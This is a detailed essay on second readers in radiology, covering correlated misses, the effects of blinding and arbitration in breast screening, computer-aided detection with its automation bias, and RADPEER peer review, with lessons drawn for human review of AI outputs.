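Suppose that each of two readers misses 25% of cancers. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a given cancer is 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%. In practice readers tend to miss the same cancers. Errors are correlated when two reviewers fail on the same cases more often than chance would predict, and the share that both miss is then

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each reader's miss rate and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. A ρ of 0 means that one reader's miss gives no clue to whether the other will miss the same cancer, and a ρ of 1 means that they always miss the same ones. With p at 25% and ρ at 0.4, both readers miss 0.0625 + 0.4 × 0.1875, or 13.75%. That is more than twice the figure for independent readers.

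Subtracting this from p gives the share of all cancers that only the second reader detects, p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). At a 25% miss rate, a second reader adds 18.75 percentage points if the two readers' errors are independent and 11.25 if their errors have a correlation of 0.4. At any miss rate, a correlation of 0.4 removes 40% of the gain from an independent second reader, and a correlation of 1 removes all of it.

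Readers can have correlated errors without communicating, because faint cancers, like the faint lesions of 1947, are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all cancers are plain and half are faint, and any reader misses 5% of the plain ones and 45% of the faint ones. The average miss rate is still 25%, but two readers in separate rooms will both miss the same cancer about 10% of the time, rather than the 6.25% expected if their errors were independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. Shared training, a shared blind spot, or letting the second reader see the first reader's decision would raise the correlation further. Blinding removes only the last of these causes.

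### What second readers find

Outside screening, Geijer and Geijer collected 46 studies of double reading in ordinary hospital work and reported discrepancy rates between readers of 0.4 to 22%. The lowest rate comes from a study of 1,081 emergency head scans, in which specialist neuroradiologists found four clinically significant errors. The 22% comes from a children's hospital that reread 773 cases sent from elsewhere. These are very different tasks, and some of the listed studies exceed that range, depending on what counts as a discrepancy. In one, two readers of CT scans from injured patients differed on 30% of 512 cases, but the difference changed the patient's care in only 2.3%.

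A discrepancy also doesn't show which reader was right. Two of the studies had later diagnoses for some cases, and the specialist who read second was more accurate in 84% of those cases in one study and 90% in the other. Geijer and Geijer concluded that reading everything twice takes a lot of working time for a modest benefit, and that departments might do better to reserve it for high-risk examinations.

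The study in their review where single readers detected 33% of lung cancers on chest films also tested pairs of readers. Pairs who read separately, with a case counted as positive if either reader thought so, detected 46%. Pairs who conferred and agreed on an answer detected 37%. Conferring removed most of the extra detections, but it also removed the extra false alarms. Specificity was 92% for single readers and for pairs who conferred, but 87% for pairs who read separately.

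Duijm and colleagues provide the most detailed account of how readers perform in screening. They followed 106,093 Dutch mammograms from 2003 to 2006, which eight radiologists read in 28 different pairs. A single radiologist detected 63.9% of the cancers found at screening or in the following two years. Individual radiologists ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%, and their years of experience did not explain the differences. Adding a second radiologist and having the two discuss disagreements raised sensitivity to 68.6%. Recalling every woman either radiologist wanted to recall would have raised it to 68.8%, with one more cancer detected for 25 more referrals.

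The benefit of a second reading depended a lot on who did it. Two of the eight radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught.

Two radiographers had also read every film before the radiologists, who did not know the radiographers' decisions. If every positive opinion had led to a recall, one radiologist plus the two radiographers would have detected 75.2% of cancers. That is higher than the rate for two radiologists, but it would have meant recalling 1.96% of women instead of 1.36%. The radiographers flagged 713 examinations that the radiologists had passed. Two radiologists then looked at these again, knowing what the radiographers had marked, and referred 122 of the women, 36 of whom had cancer. If they had referred all 713, they would have found 28 more cancers.

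The formula for correlated errors can be used to estimate from such results how much readers' misses overlap. The estimates below assume both readers are equally good. The first three rows come from studies in Geijer and Geijer's review, and the last from Duijm and colleagues. The fourth is a later series of 99,013 digital mammograms from the same part of the Netherlands, which radiologists read blinded.

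| Task | Caught by one reader | Caught by either of two | Expected if errors were independent | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 80% | 91% | 96% | 0.31 |
| Barium enema | 68% | 82% | 90% | 0.36 |
| Lung cancer on chest films | 33% | 46% | 55% | 0.41 |
| Dutch mammograms, blinded | 71% | 81% | 92% | 0.54 |
| Dutch mammograms, not blinded | 64% | 69% | 87% | 0.79 |

In every case the second reader added less than would be expected if the two readers' errors were independent. The correlations in screening look higher partly because the totals include interval cancers, some of which were invisible at the screen and so count as missed by both readers. The gap between the two Dutch series is in the direction expected if unblinded readers follow each other. It doesn't prove that they do, because between the two series the programme changed from film to digital images and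 readers began to recall more than twice as many women. Duijm's second readers were also supposed to decide before looking at the first opinion, though the team conceded that this might not always have worked.

### The extra cancers in England

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), by Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick and colleagues, is the largest test of what second readers add in routine practice. They analysed a year of records for 805,206 women at 33 English centres, all of which used arbitration. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration reduced the final figure to 4.08%. The centres therefore recalled fewer women than their first readers alone would have, and still detected more cancers.

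Second readers alone found 627 of the 7,055 cancers, or 8.9%. That is one extra cancer for about every 1,280 second readings. At the reading times the European Commission gives, each extra cancer took 12 to 17 hours of a reader's time to find, not counting arbitration.

These extra cancers were milder on average. Of the cancers that only the second reader found, 30.5% were ductal carcinoma in situ, meaning abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, compared with 22.0% of the rest. The extra invasive tumours averaged 14.2 millimetres across, compared with 16.7 for the others. They had spread to fewer lymph nodes and tended to be of lower grade, meaning they looked less aggressive under the microscope. The blinded Dutch series showed a similar difference in grade.

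Second readers may be catching dangerous cancers early, when treatment works best, or they may be adding to overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could not tell which from one year of data. The Health Research Authority's *Second film-readers and Test threshold relaxation in Breast Screening* describes a further cohort study of the patients' outcomes, led by Taylor-Phillips.

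Some difference of this kind is almost inevitable, since whatever one competent reader overlooks and another catches will tend to be hard to see, and small, faint breast cancers are often less advanced. The same isn't true of text, where a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose is easy to overlook and may be the most dangerous error in the document. The milder cancers in England are therefore a poor reason to assume that a second reviewer of AI outputs would catch only trivial mistakes.

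The researchers acknowledged another difficulty in remarks quoted by Radiology Business. A first reader knows that a colleague will look at the same mammogram and that arbitration will filter out some unnecessary recalls. A reader without either safeguard might set a different threshold for recall. The 8.9% therefore measures what the second reader contributes within a team. If a programme dropped its second readers, the share of cancers it missed as a result might be higher or lower.

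### Seeing the first reader's verdict

In his 1967 book on error in radiology, M. J. Smith coined the term "alliterative error" for when a reader repeats an earlier reader's mistake after seeing that reader's opinion. He thought it happened because radiologists read the previous report before forming their own view, and then tend to agree with it. The mistake could be a missed abnormality or a harmless finding whose importance the first reader had overstated. Radiologists often mention alliterative error, but for decades hardly anyone measured it.

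Cooper and colleagues did so in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, using records from a randomised trial of reading order that English centres ran between 2012 and 2014. The records covered 1,119,191 women at 43 centres, with 418 first readers, 420 second readers and 9,656 cancers. The second reader was blinded to the first reader's opinion for 34.2% of the women. Fourteen centres blinded second readers, 23 did not, and 6 used both practices. Second readers at blinded centres could have looked up the first opinion in the paper notes, but few would have had the time.

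If second readers follow first readers, those who can see the earlier decision should disagree with it less. When the first reader had recalled a woman, unblinded second readers disagreed in 33.0% of cases and blinded ones in 38.6%. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that allowed for the woman's age, whether it was her first screen, and differences between readers and centres. For a woman of average age at her first screen, it gave these probabilities that the second reader would recall her:

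| First reader's decision | Second reader not blinded | Second reader blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| No recall | 2.32% | 2.33% |

Seeing that the first reader had recalled a woman made second readers about five percentage points more likely to recall her too. Seeing that the first reader had passed her made no difference. Smith had described readers being influenced by both kinds of decision, but the English readers were influenced only by recalls.

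Cases go to arbitration mainly when the two readers disagree. If an unblinded second reader goes along with a doubtful recall, the woman is sent for tests without a third opinion that might have spared her them. The final figures fit this account. Centres recalled 3.96% of women after arbitration when second readers were blinded, compared with 4.16% when they were not. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer with blinding and 20.6% without. Blinding made no clear difference to the number of cancers detected.

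All of these differences are small, and some of the gap in recalls probably has nothing to do with blinding. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%), even though they had no earlier decision to copy. This difference of 0.26 percentage points is more than half the raw difference of 0.45 points among second readers. First readers may have behaved differently when they knew that a colleague would see their decision, but the blinded centres may simply have had better readers, or women who were easier to screen.

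To address this, Cooper and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 179,573 women at the six mixed centres, where the comparison is less likely to reflect differences between centres. The result for recalls was almost the same, which strengthens the finding, although readers at those centres chose when to work blinded and may have chosen differently for different sessions. The five-point shift in agreement is harder to attribute to such differences, because it appears only when the first reader had recalled the woman. A centre with generally stricter readers should show some difference in the other cases too.

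### What happens to the disagreements

A Dutch study of blinding appeared to find the opposite. It covered 87,487 mammograms between 2009 and 2011, in a programme that recalled every woman whose readers disagreed. Readers alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded reading, so differences between centres can't explain the result as easily as in England.

| | England, blinded | England, not blinded | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, not blinded |
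|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | Arbitration | Arbitration | All recalled | All recalled |
| Women recalled | 3.96% | 4.16% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% | 22% | 23% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 screens | 8.8 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 75.5% |

The English and Dutch sensitivities are not comparable, because the English researchers counted interval cancers over three years and the Dutch over two. Blinding lowered recalls in England. In the Netherlands, it raised sensitivity by more than seven percentage points but also led to about four more recalls per 1,000 women, and Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues, in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, found that more women had a needle biopsy.

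The rule for disagreements explains part of the contrast. In England, a blinded reader who disagrees sends the case to arbitration, which often decides against recall. In the Netherlands, the same disagreement led straight to a recall. More disagreement therefore meant fewer recalls in England and more in the Netherlands.

Where either reader can recall a woman, a second reader who copies a colleague's recall changes nothing, because she would have been recalled anyway. Unblinded reading can lower the number of recalls only if second readers hold back after seeing that a colleague has passed the woman, or if first readers change their behaviour. Dutch second readers therefore seem to have deferred to colleagues who passed a woman, unlike English ones. One possible reason is that a Dutch reader who overruled a colleague sent the woman to hospital on a single opinion, while an English reader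 who did so only asked for a third opinion. People may find it easier to contradict a colleague when someone else will settle the matter. Neither study tested this, but anyone designing a two-person review of AI outputs could easily do so by varying what happens after the second reviewer objects.

The Dutch team later estimated how arbitration would have changed their programme's results. They gave the disagreements to a third radiologist and counted those women as recalled only if the third reader agreed. The recall rate fell to 2.2% with blinded reading and 2.3% without, and the share of recalled women who had cancer rose to 31.2% with blinding and 27.5% without. Blinded reading now looked slightly better on both measures, as in England. But its sensitivity fell from 83.1% to 76%, because the third reader had dismissed cancers that one of the first two had caught. The third reader knew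 that the decision would not affect a patient, so the loss may be smaller in practice.

Norwegian records show that real panels make this mistake too. Consensus meetings there dismissed 40,312 screenings that at least one reader had thought suspicious, and 117 of the women screened developed an interval cancer. The dismissed screenings were 3.9% of the total but accounted for 6.5% of the interval cancers. Most dismissals were correct, and recalling all 40,312 women would have caused many needless tests. But women whom a reader had flagged remained at higher risk after the panel cleared them. Similarly, if an organisation sends disputed AI outputs to a senior reviewer, the objections that the reviewer overruled are a good place to start looking for missed errors.

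## Computer-aided detection as the first machine second reader (1998 to 2015)

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on an image for the radiologist to examine. Most American radiologists could not bill for a second human reading of a mammogram, but from the early 2000s they could bill for using CAD as a second reader. Within ten years of CAD's approval, American radiologists were using it on most screening mammograms, which makes it one of the earliest cases of experts reviewing a machine's output on a large scale.

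### How the software worked

Most of the research concerns ImageChecker, made by R2 Technology. It marked anything on a digitised mammogram that resembled a mass or a cluster of tiny calcium deposits. It did not explain its marks and was not designed to judge whether a marked spot was cancer. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites earlier tests in which it marked about 90% of cancers but placed an average of 2.06 marks on each case. At that rate, a reader who used it to screen 1,000 women had to consider about 2,000 marks, nearly all of them false, since screening finds about 5 cancers per 1,000 women.

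Readers had instructions to examine the mammogram and form an opinion before consulting the marks and looking again at those places. A mark could lead a reader to recall a woman, but a missing mark was no reason to drop a suspicion. If readers followed these instructions, CAD could only add recalls. The device's 1998 label accordingly stated that "the potential for missed lesions is not increased" when readers used it as labelled. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) later found this statement hard to reconcile with their data.

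### Approval, payment and the early studies

The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998. In 2001, radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 the share had reached 74%, a figure that *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* also gives. Medicare eventually paid about $7 per examination and many private insurers paid more than $20, totalling over $400 million a year.

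The early results seemed to justify the money. In 2001 Freer and Ulissey reported on 12,860 women screened at a centre in Texas. CAD increased the number of cancers detected by 19.5% and raised the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%. According to CancerNetwork, Freer told a radiology congress that no other new technology had raised the centre's detection rate by 20% at once. But at a typical detection rate of 4 per 1,000, that increase is at most about ten cancers. In *Screening mammograms*, Morton, Whaley and colleagues (2006) found a smaller gain. Across 21,349 mammograms, CAD added 8 cancers to the 105 that radiologists had found by themselves.

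In both studies, the radiologist recorded a decision before seeing the marks and another afterwards. This design measures how many more cancers radiologists find with CAD, but it can't show whether they missed any because they expected help. A radiologist who knows software will follow may search less carefully the first time, which makes the unaided reading look worse and the gain from the marks look larger.

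### What happened in routine practice

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published the first large challenge to CAD in 2007. They linked 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states to cancer registries, and compared results at seven of the facilities before and after those facilities introduced the software. Specificity fell by three percentage points and biopsies rose by a fifth, but the cancer detection rate hardly changed. The researchers estimated that facilities using CAD would recall about 157 more women for each extra cancer found. Sensitivity appeared to rise, but the evidence was weak because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so the rise could have been chance or a real benefit.

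Fenton's group followed this in 2011 with a much larger study of 1.6 million film mammograms in seven states. Yee (2011) reports in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* that CAD was again associated with lower specificity and made no clear difference to sensitivity for invasive cancer. According to Radiology Today, CAD also did not help find invasive tumours at a smaller size or earlier stage.

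In 2015 Constance Lehman of the University of Washington and colleagues answered two objections that defenders of CAD could still raise to these studies: that the images were of an outdated kind and that the radiologists were new to the software. They used 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

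| | Film, before CAD (2007 study) | Film, after CAD (2007 study) | Digital, without CAD (2015 study) | Digital, with CAD (2015 study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Of these, ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

In both studies, CAD seems to have shifted detection towards ductal carcinoma in situ, which often shows up as the calcium deposits the software was good at marking.

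The most worrying result was that 107 radiologists who sometimes read with CAD and sometimes without had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman's team advised caution about this comparison. These radiologists used CAD for most of their work, and they may have used it more on difficult cases. The difference was barely statistically significant.

Robert Nishikawa, a physicist at the University of Chicago who had worked on CAD for years, argued that most such studies were invalid. According to AuntMinnie (2011), he said that well-designed ones showed a modest rise in sensitivity and in recalls, and that users should hope CAD finds cancers earlier, not that it finds more of them. This makes sense, because if CAD finds a tumour this year that the reader would otherwise have found next year, the detection rate rises once and then settles back. But with earlier detection, tumours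 should eventually be smaller and less advanced when found, and Fenton's group had looked for this in 2011 without finding it.

### One reader with CAD against two readers

In Britain, the alternative to CAD was a second human reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports CADET II, a trial of 31,057 women at three English centres. Most of the women had their mammograms read by two people and, separately, by one person with CAD. Of the 227 cancers that either method found, double reading detected 199 and single reading with CAD detected 198. The recall rate was 3.4% for double reading and 3.9% for single reading with CAD.

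The two totals are almost equal, but double reading found 29 cancers that the single reader with CAD missed, and missed 28 that the single reader with CAD found. The percentages also exclude any cancer that both methods missed.

CADET II is the strongest evidence in CAD's favour, although it had no group of single readers working without CAD. In Taylor-Phillips's later English records, first readers found 91% of the cancers that their centres detected, which suggests that such a group would have found roughly 181 cancers in CADET II. CAD may therefore have added around 17, though part of the difference could come from readers being more willing to recall women. The trial is compatible with the American results if CAD helps readers who recall few women and have time to consider its marks, but nobody has shown that this is the explanation.

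### When the software marked nothing

An earlier British trial let researchers examine individual decisions. Fifty readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with CAD and once without. On average, CAD made no significant difference. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (2005), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that CAD had opposite effects that cancelled out in the average.

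Without CAD, the readers missed a cancer in 741 of 2,994 decisions. The software had marked the right spot in 314 of those, so acting on all of those marks would have raised sensitivity by 10.5 percentage points. With CAD, readers got 220 decisions right that they got wrong without it, and 202 wrong that they got right without it. Much of this variation must be ordinary inconsistency, like that of Yerushalmy's reader N. But the gains outnumbered the losses only when the software had marked the cancer correctly. In those cases, 147 decisions were better with CAD and 113 were worse. When the software had missed the cancer, 73 were better and 89 were worse.

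The trial included few cancers that the software had missed, so the group had already built a set of 60 cases to study them. The set contained 30 cancers, and on 20 of these the software had either put no marks or marked only the wrong places. Twenty readers from the trial read the set with CAD. They did so badly that the researchers suspected the cases were impossible and asked 19 other readers to judge the same set without CAD. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

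| Type of case | Read with CAD | Read without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. With those six excluded, readers detected 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

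This is an example of automation bias, which means favouring a machine's suggestion over other evidence and so accepting its false alarms or its misses. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with CAD recalled fewer women in every row of the table, even where the software had marked the cancer correctly, which suggests that these readers were less inclined to recall anyone. That might account for about 9 points of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers. The readers had also learned in the earlier trial that the software rarely missed a cancer, and nobody warned them that this set was different. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

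### Stronger and weaker readers

Povyakalo and colleagues reanalyzed the 50-reader trial and scored each reader's unaided ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. They then compared the 45 cancers that most readers had found unaided with the 15 that at least half had missed. CAD raised the 44 weaker readers' sensitivity on the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six strongest readers' sensitivity on the hard cancers by 14.5 points.

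CAD can clearly affect readers differently, but the evidence that it harms the best ones is thin. The loss among them rests on about 90 decisions, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the pattern. The loss could also reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for an unusually good result to do less well the next time. Unaided, the top six found 40% of the hard cancers and the others 29%, so a fall to about 26% with CAD is roughly what would happen if their lead had been mostly luck. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the ability score was only weakly related to sensitivity. A later test, *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, found small gains for both specialists (81% to 84%) and trainees (75% to 78%).

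### Why the marks did not help more

The usual explanation is that the software produced too many false marks and that readers learned to ignore them. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012) tested readers on cancers that radiologists had missed in practice and found that readers ignored more than two-thirds of the marks. But readers do not ignore marks altogether. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, an Italian test with 19 radiologists and an average of 2.8 marks per case, CAD raised the share of cancers identified from 32% to 42% and the recall rate for women without cancer from 17% to 24%.

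Readers also dismissed correct marks, probably because a mark alone does little to correct a decision error. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, one group of developers instead tested software that displayed nothing until the reader clicked on a suspicious place, and then showed a rating of how likely it was to be malignant. Readers detected more cancers without taking longer. The rating helps readers decide about places they find suspicious, but it can't help a reader who never looks at the right place.

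Some defenders of CAD blamed readers for not using it in the intended order, which was to read the mammogram first and then check the marks. Alberdi and colleagues did observe readers departing from their instructions. One said of a mammogram that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", and others treated the lack of a mark as a reason not to recall. This was easy to do because the marks were on the same printout on which readers recorded their findings. Nobody knows how often radiologists looked at the marks first in routine practice, because the large American studies recorded only whether CAD was in use. Even in the intended order, a reader who has formed a suspicion can still abandon it on seeing that the software marked nothing there, unless the first opinion is already on record.

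Relying on the absence of marks was reasonable. In the 50-reader trial, roughly 30% of normal cases had no marks, compared with 5 to 10% of cancers, so an unmarked case was only about a quarter as likely as the average case to contain cancer. Alberdi and colleagues concluded that an instruction to ignore the absence of marks was "possibly psychologically impossible to satisfy", and wrong in principle because the absence is informative. They suggested giving readers a rule for how much weight an unmarked area deserves, and occasionally inserting test cases with known software errors.

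The software also tended to miss the same cancers as its users. It marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 hard ones. Reader and software both missed the cancer in about 14% of decisions, which implies a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between their misses, depending on the published count of software misses used. The misses of two radiologists who read separately are about as correlated. Alberdi and colleagues proposed tuning CAD to the cancers that people find hard, even if its overall accuracy did not improve.

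### What better software would change

Many radiologists now regard these as the faults of "traditional CAD", which worked far less well than modern AI. False marks are less of a problem with modern AI. Park, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings*, measured a specificity of about 91% for an AI system, whereas ImageChecker left only 23 to 41% of normal cases unmarked in the British test sets. The difference is large, although the figures are not strictly comparable, because all the women in the newer study had cancer and the normal images presumably came from their other breast. Readers also have less reason to dismiss marks when most of them are right.

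More accurate software does not stop readers from relying on the absence of marks, and may make them rely on it more. Suppose software misses 25 of 100 cancers, and that leaving those 25 unmarked lowers readers' detection of them from 54% to 33%, as in the British experiment. Readers then miss about 5 cancers that they would have found unaided. If better software misses only 10 and the effect on readers is the same, they miss about 2 such cancers. But if they trust it so much that they find none of the 10, they again miss about 5. The better software would probably still do more good overall, because it would mark more of the cancers that readers miss. But its remaining errors would be harder to catch, and readers would have fewer chances to learn that it makes them.

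Accuracy also doesn't ensure that people form an opinion before seeing the output, and a reliable tool makes it more tempting to skip that step. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a 2026 article by Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, attributes CAD's failure partly to how radiologists read alongside it. It cites a July 2026 study in which readers' sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when a modern AI wrongly cleared a case.

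## Peer review and peer learning (2002 to 2026)

Peer review, as American radiologists use the term, grades a sample of finished reports, mainly to monitor the people who wrote them, whereas double reading adds a second opinion before a report takes effect. The best-known peer review system is RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) introduced in 2002. More than 10,000 radiologists, about a third of those in the United States, had taken part by the time *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) reviewed its record.

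### How RADPEER works

A radiologist reading a new scan usually looks at the patient's earlier scans and the reports colleagues wrote on them. In a RADPEER review, the radiologist also grades the earlier report and submits the score through a website. According to ACR's *RADPEER* (2019), the review requires no extra interpretive work. The department head can then compare each radiologist's figures with those of the group and of all participants.

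The original scale ran from 1, for agreement, to 4, for missing a diagnosis that radiologists should almost always make. ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* gives the present version:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the report |
| 2a | An understandable miss, unlikely to be significant |
| 2b | An understandable miss, likely to be significant |
| 3a | Radiologists should get this right most of the time, but the error is unlikely to matter clinically |
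| 3b | Radiologists should get this right most of the time, and the error is likely to matter clinically |

A committee or the department's chair should look at every score of 2b or worse before it goes on the permanent record.

The sample is not random. Only patients with an earlier scan of the same area come up for review, and the College sets no minimum number of reviews per radiologist. Radiologists are supposed to grade every earlier report they come across, but O'Keeffe and colleagues point out that they often skip the review when they are busy, and probably skip the most complex cases.

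In six earlier series collected by O'Keeffe and colleagues, reviewers disagreed with 2.9 to 4.4% of reports and disagreed seriously with 0.2 to 3.0%. The 3.0% figure comes from a 1998 study of community hospitals that predates RADPEER. In the three later series that reported serious disagreements separately, the rate was 0.8% or less.

O'Keeffe's group also ran its own programme at outpatient clinics in Edmonton, Canada, using software that picked cases at random. One of the three authors had developed the software and worked for its vendor. Ten radiologists reviewed 1,705 reports and disagreed with 12 (0.7%). They agreed with all 385 mammogram reports. If most of those mammograms were routine screens, there would have been only about two cancers among them, so near-perfect agreement was likely however carefully anyone read them.

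### What blind re-reading finds

Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015), in *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, measured how often specialists at a Montreal hospital disagreed when the second reader could not see the first report. Over a year they picked 119 scans at random and put each one back into the next day's work as if it were new. The eight neuroradiologists knew that a study was under way, but they could not tell which cases belonged to it, and those cases made up less than 1% of their patients.

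The team expected a discrepancy rate of around 5%, since peer review studies in the field had reported 3 to 6%. Instead, in 15.1% of cases, the two reports contradicted each other on a clinically relevant finding or one of them omitted it. For example, one reader reported a destructive lesion in the bone at the base of the skull that the other did not mention. In another 9.2% of cases, both reports included the finding but differed on its location or severity. With only 119 scans, the true rate for the first group could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 23%, but even 10% is well above the peer review figures.

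| Material | Could the second reader see the first report? | Any disagreement | Serious disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six peer review series | Yes | 2.9–4.4% | 0.2–3.0% |
| Edmonton clinics | Yes | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Pooled CT studies, not blinded | Yes | – | 2.0% |
| Pooled CT studies, blinded | No | – | 12.1% |
| Montreal head CT | No | 24.4% | – |
| Massachusetts General abdominal CT, 2010 | No | – | 26–32% |

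Part of the gap arises because these studies count different things. Guérin and colleagues counted even trivial omissions, and most of the discrepancies had no effect on the patient's care. Peer review also covers many normal films, which give reviewers less to disagree about. But the pooled CT figures, from a meta-analysis that Guérin and colleagues cite, count only major discrepancies, and the rate was still six times as high when the second reader was blinded. The blinded figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 29.4%), and the blinded studies may have differed from the others in ways besides blinding.

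Anchoring probably explains some of the remaining gap. A reviewer who starts from a colleague's finished report needs a reason to object to it, and also has a new scan to read. In England, even second readers who shared responsibility for the decision were more likely to choose recall after seeing that a colleague had chosen it.

Reviewers also usually know whose report they are grading, and some writers attribute the low rates to a reluctance to criticise colleagues. A score of 1 needs no further action, but a bad score goes to a committee and counts against a colleague who may soon be grading the reviewer's own reports. In one programme that O'Keeffe and colleagues describe, reviewers could add written comments, and some reports were given a 1 despite comments that warranted a 2.

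Reviewers can also avoid an awkward case by not reviewing it. The Edmonton reviewers were volunteers, and the software prompted them during their routine work, yet they left 24% of their assigned reviews undone. One reviewer completed only 75 of 288. Some reviews were impossible because the old images were missing, but the programme did not record why reviews were skipped, so nobody knows how many of the skipped cases were difficult.

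RADPEER reviewers, unlike blind re-readers, can see the newer scan. This should make disagreements more common, because a tumour that was faint last year may now be obvious. Reviewers still record few serious errors, which suggests that strong pressures reduce the number of disagreements they record.

### What a low rate of disagreement can mean

If reviewers never object by mistake, the rate of recorded disagreement is the share of reports that are wrong multiplied by the share of those that reviewers catch. A disagreement rate of 0.6% could mean that 0.6% of the reports were wrong and the reviewers caught all of them, or that 6% were wrong and they caught a tenth. A low rate of recorded disagreement therefore does not show that the reviewed work is good.

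The same is true of a company whose staff accept 99% of an AI system's drafts. Unlike radiologists, these reviewers don't risk offending a colleague. But they still see the draft before forming their own view, and objecting usually takes more work than approving. To learn anything about the quality of the drafts, the company needs a separate estimate of the share of errors its reviewers catch.

### Whether reviewers agree on the scores

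In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (Bender, Linnau and colleagues, 2012), 21 specialists scored the same 25 cases, all of which a previous reviewer had rated as serious discrepancies. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.11 on the full scale. It rose only to 0.20 when the researchers reduced the scores to whether the case was bad enough to need further review. In 20 of the 25 cases, the specialists did not agree that there had been a discrepancy.

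These figures may exaggerate the disagreement. Kappa tends to be low when the cases are all similar, and one dissenter among 21 raters is enough to break unanimity. But agreement matters most for serious discrepancies, because those scores have consequences for a colleague. Reviewers also differ in how readily they give bad scores. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite a RADPEER study in which individual radiologists at the same institution gave a score of 2 to between 0 and 7.3% of the reports they reviewed.

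Even if every reviewer scored perfectly, there would usually be too few reviews to identify a weak radiologist. In RADPEER's pilot, fewer than 10% of participants completed more than 200 reviews. Suppose colleagues review 200 of a radiologist's reports and the average rate of serious disagreement is 0.4%. The expected number of serious disagreements is then 0.8 for an average radiologist and 1.6 for one who makes twice as many serious errors. By chance, the weaker radiologist would have none about one time in five, and the average one would have two or more about as often.

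### Peer learning

David Larson and a colleague argued in 2011 that peer review could act as a coach or a judge but could not do both well. In peer learning, the alternative that Larson and others promoted, radiologists choose instructive cases and do not score them. Donnelly, Larson and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning*, describe how it worked at their four institutions. Radiologists submit cases they find through conversations with other doctors, surgical and pathology results, complaints, or comparisons of new scans with old ones. They label each case a "learning opportunity" or a "great call", meaning a correct finding that another radiologist could easily have missed. The original reader gets confidential feedback, and the department discusses the most useful cases, without names, at a regular conference. If a case exposes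 a fault in the department's procedures, someone takes responsibility for fixing it.

The main argument for peer learning is that people will not voluntarily report their mistakes to a system that may use those mistakes against them. Donnelly and colleagues add that participants in their old review meetings spent much of the time arguing over which score to give an error and little discussing how to prevent future errors.

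Random review is also an inefficient way to find serious errors. Jason Itri of the University of Virginia and colleagues found 44 minor discrepancies and no major ones in nearly 1,700 random reviews, according to Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review*. O'Keeffe and colleagues estimated that finding one important disagreement takes 125 to 200 reviews, but their range of rates, 0.2 to 0.8%, implies 125 to 500.

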